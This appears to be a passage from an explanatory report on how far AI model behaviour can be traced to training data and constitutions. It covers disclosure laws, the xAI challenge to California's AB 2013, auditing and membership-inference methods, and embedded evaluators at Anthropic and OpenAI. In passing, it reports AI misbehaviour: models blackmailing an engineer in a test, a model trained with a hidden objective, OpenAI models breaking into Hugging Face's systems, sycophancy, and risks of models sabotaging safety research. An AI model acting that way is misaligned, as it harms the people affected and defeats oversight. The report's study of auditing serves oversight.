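Kutasov and colleagues describe one way this happens. To produce the advice in the table above, they divided the constitution into sections. Claude wrote dilemmas for users to ask about, revised them and drafted replies. It then reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to follow it more closely. The researchers then trained the new model on the results. By the time a sentence from the constitution affects the weights, a model has turned it into several other texts, each of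 which may add or lose something.

The final rewriting step clearly matters, since misaligned actions rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent without it. But a second draft may be better for many reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular sentence of the constitution was responsible. The constitution also doesn't directly mention the situations in the blackmail test, so if a model declines to blackmail the engineer, nobody can trace that decision to a clause about blackmail.

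A model may also know what its constitution contains without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

A constitution is good evidence of what its authors wanted but weak evidence of why a model did something. A developer could learn more by changing one clause, regenerating the training data and retraining the model. Suppose a clause requires the assistant to send parents to a doctor whenever they ask about antibiotics, and the developer replaces it with one requiring the assistant to explain the usual advice and its exceptions. If the retrained assistant still only sends parents to a doctor, its caution has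 some other source, even though the old clause described that behavior perfectly.

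## Who can see the record, and can outsiders check it?

A developer can test whether a clause in its constitution caused a behaviour because it has the training data, the saved models and the computers to train again. A hospital that buys the finished assistant has none of these. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins using rewards and training records that outsiders couldn't see, so outsiders have to trust its account. The laws now in force mainly require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but many auditors want the data itself, the saved models and the training logs.

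### What developers have to publish

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. A company must name the large public datasets it used, describe its web crawlers, and disclose whether it used licensed data, customers' data or synthetic text. It must also list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. It gives the total amount of text only as a range, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A hospital might find a medical website on the list but couldn't learn from the summary whether the model had trained on that site's page about tetracycline.

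This duty began in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires technical documentation that regulators can request but the public can't see. This must cover where the data came from and how the company cleaned and filtered it, so a regulator can get much closer to an audit than a reader of the public summary can.

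California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain personal information or protected works, and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data. The law covers free systems and releases since 2022. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, so a company that fine-tuned a model to answer Californian parents' questions would need to publish a summary too. AB 2013 sets no penalties, but the state would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

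Companies have published very little detail under the law. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also names only broad categories.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed some of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for naming its five largest sources of public data. One sentence could have earned that point, since the sample answer just names two well-known collections,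 The Pile and Common Crawl. OpenAI did earn a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how to block it. Website owners can therefore block the crawler from now on, but they can't find out whether it has already taken their pages.

### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It argues that the law is too vague, that it forces the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that making xAI reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it.

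California replies that the summaries are facts about a product, which a state can require companies to disclose under a less demanding legal test. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general calling them "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also supports disclosure. It argues in a brief, described on its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that transparency laws can break up technology companies' monopoly on information about their systems.

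On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. In its appeal, xAI called this decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. Its ruling will decide only whether California can enforce the law against xAI while the case continues.

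xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California answers that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. That is a good answer as long as summaries stay as general as OpenAI's, which would teach a rival almost nothing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, likewise calls the law modest on its face. But the 12 topics are open-ended, and one of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A summary detailed enough to help an auditor trace a behaviour would give xAI a much stronger case.

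In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objects that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own trade secrets. A list of public sources can have commercial value even if nothing on it is secret, but that is a weak reason for refusing to tell an illustrator whether her drawings are on it.

### The choices a summary leaves out

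A more detailed list of contents might not help much either. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why someone put it there. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers select pages. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Outsiders know just as little about how companies label and evaluate their data. Orr adds that people usually write the documentation afterwards, as a tidy account that omits the decisions they could have made differently.

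AB 2013 requires developers to disclose why they processed their data, but the answer "to improve quality and safety" might be enough. The law also requires them to disclose whether they used synthetic data. Olmo 3's developers could truthfully have answered "yes" without mentioning that they had paired a large teacher model with a tiny one, the choice Blank and colleagues linked to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality was a scoring method, so a description of its datasets could easily leave it out.

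### What access is worth

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

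This is suggestive, but four teams are very few. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The winning teams also had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show how much the data contributed. The researchers had planted the objective partly by training on documents that described it, and a search of the data can find such documents. Access to the data would probably have helped less with a behaviour like Olmo 3's sycophancy, where none of the examples looked suspicious.

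Another argument for deeper access is that the finished model is only the last of many versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only that last version, shortly before release. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, thinks such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

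Apollo Research distinguishes three levels of access to a training run. At the first, evaluators could test only the intermediate checkpoints. At the second, they could also inspect the fine-tuning datasets, the reinforcement learning tasks and the answers the model wrote during training. At the deepest level, the developer would document the decisions it made in response to what it saw, such as adding a dataset halfway through.

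Companies worry that auditors could leak their secrets. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* responds that training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so a developer could let auditors read it on the company's own machines and limit how much they copy out. Other secrets can be leaked in a sentence or two, including, according to the article, the sources of reinforcement learning data. A company may therefore find it safer to let an auditor read ten thousand training tasks than to reveal who supplied them, though an audit of origins needs both kinds of information.

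### Checking the data by rerunning the training

Even if a developer hands over a complete list of a model's training data, an auditor still has to check that the model was trained on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to do this without trusting the developer.

The developer first commits to its data by giving the auditor a hash, a short string calculated from the files. Changing a single word in the files would change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different files with the same hash. The developer also commits to its code, its random choices and the checkpoints it saves during training. The auditor then picks two neighbouring checkpoints, trains the earlier one on the data the developer says came next, and compares the result with the later one.

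The auditor can't afford to rerun everything. Checkpoints might, for example, divide training into 1,000 segments. If the developer secretly used other data in ten of them, rerunning 50 random segments would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, and rerunning 300 would have a 97 percent chance. If the developer cheated in only one segment, 50 reruns would have a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the full training run cost as much as the largest Olmo 3 run, rerunning 50 segments would cost roughly $140,000.

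A check that takes less compute helps the auditor choose which segments to rerun. Models tend to predict text unusually well just after training on it. If a checkpoint predicts the listed data no better than other text, the developer may not have trained on that data when it claims it did. This check is less useful for finding a few thousand undisclosed examples, such as the bad advice that can cause emergent misalignment, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test.

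Reruns also rarely match the original run exactly, even when the developer is honest. Different processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these tiny errors grow as training continues. The auditor has to accept small differences, so a dishonest developer could try to hide a change within them.

An auditor who reruns training has to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it can convince someone that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system. For an image classifier with 10 million weights, proving each training step took about 15 minutes, though checking the proof took a fraction of a second. Proving 100,000 steps at that speed would take nearly three years, and the largest Olmo 3 model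 has 3,200 times as many weights.

Neither method can establish where the files came from. If somebody changed an age limit in a leaflet before the developer calculated the hash, every later check would still pass. An auditor would need a signed provenance record to cover the steps before training.

### Testing whether a model saw a text

A publisher that suspects a developer of using its leaflets may get no cooperation at all. It can still try a membership test, which uses a model's responses to estimate whether a text was in its training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a popular version. It takes the least predictable tokens in the text, often the bottom 20 percent, and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave them:

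score = (1/*m*) Σ log *p*(token)

where *m* is the number of tokens selected. A text the model has trained on should contain fewer big surprises and get a higher score.

On a benchmark made from Wikipedia, this test ranked a text from the training data above one from outside it about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the outside texts described events that happened after the models' training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr, in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), did better on the same benchmark using clues like dates, without querying the models.

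A fairer test compares seen and unseen texts of the same kind and period. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on models whose training data are public. In most settings, membership tests barely beat guessing. The models had seen most texts only about once among a vast number of others, and many unseen texts shared long phrases with texts in the training data.

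Even a test that works slightly better than this can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 leaflets and a developer trained a model on 100 of them. If the test flags 10 percent of those 100 and 5 percent of the other 900, it will flag 10 leaflets correctly and 45 wrongly.

In practice the publisher wouldn't know the rate of false accusations, because measuring it requires a similar model that wasn't trained on the leaflets. Zhang, Das and colleagues make this objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) and suggest planting random text in advance. A publisher could generate 1,000 random strings, put one of them in a leaflet and keep the other 999 private. A model that wasn't trained on the leaflet would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the published string the highest probability. That result would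 therefore be strong evidence of training, but any other result proves little, because the developer's filters may have deleted the string or the model may not have retained it. The publisher also needs to see the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company is giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, much the same access as its own employees.

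METR's six-person team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic gives customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models as examples of what it withholds. The examples don't include training data, but that doesn't guarantee that METR can read all of it.

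OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, under which assessors may receive source code, checkpoints and training data if their work requires them. Access to training data differs a lot between the four:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it is assessing | Training data it may see |
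|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether training encouraged this | "Relevant training data" and records of changes made to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Answers the model wrote during training |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from earlier training runs, but no datasets listed |
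| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not specified |

Apollo Research's project, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is the closest to an audit of origins. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. METR's access is also useful, because in reinforcement learning most of the training data is the model's own answers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access and will report what OpenAI refuses.

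In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

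These restrictions matter for tracing values because the reasons for a training decision may exist only in messages and people's memories. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Readers of the evaluators' reports may see little of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. Under the terms that 春夏冬 describes, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it makes the final decision on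 whether a passage falls into a category it can redact.

The hidden evidence can change an evaluator's conclusions. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR read examples of worrying behaviour that the public version omitted. It concluded that some risks of models sabotaging safety research were higher, and Anthropic's monitoring weaker, than public information suggested. METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities.

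*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A company would have to give a reason for refusing a request for information. The paper also suggests ways to protect trade secrets, such as limiting what evaluators take offsite and requiring a waiting period before they work for a competitor. Earlier visits were much more limited. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

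Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to start with the monitoring, security and alignment of models that companies use internally. Tracing the source of an ordinary pattern in a model's medical advice is unlikely to be a priority. A hospital that wanted to know why its AI assistant tended not to recommend antibiotics would have to persuade an evaluator to investigate, and the developer could still redact part of the answer.
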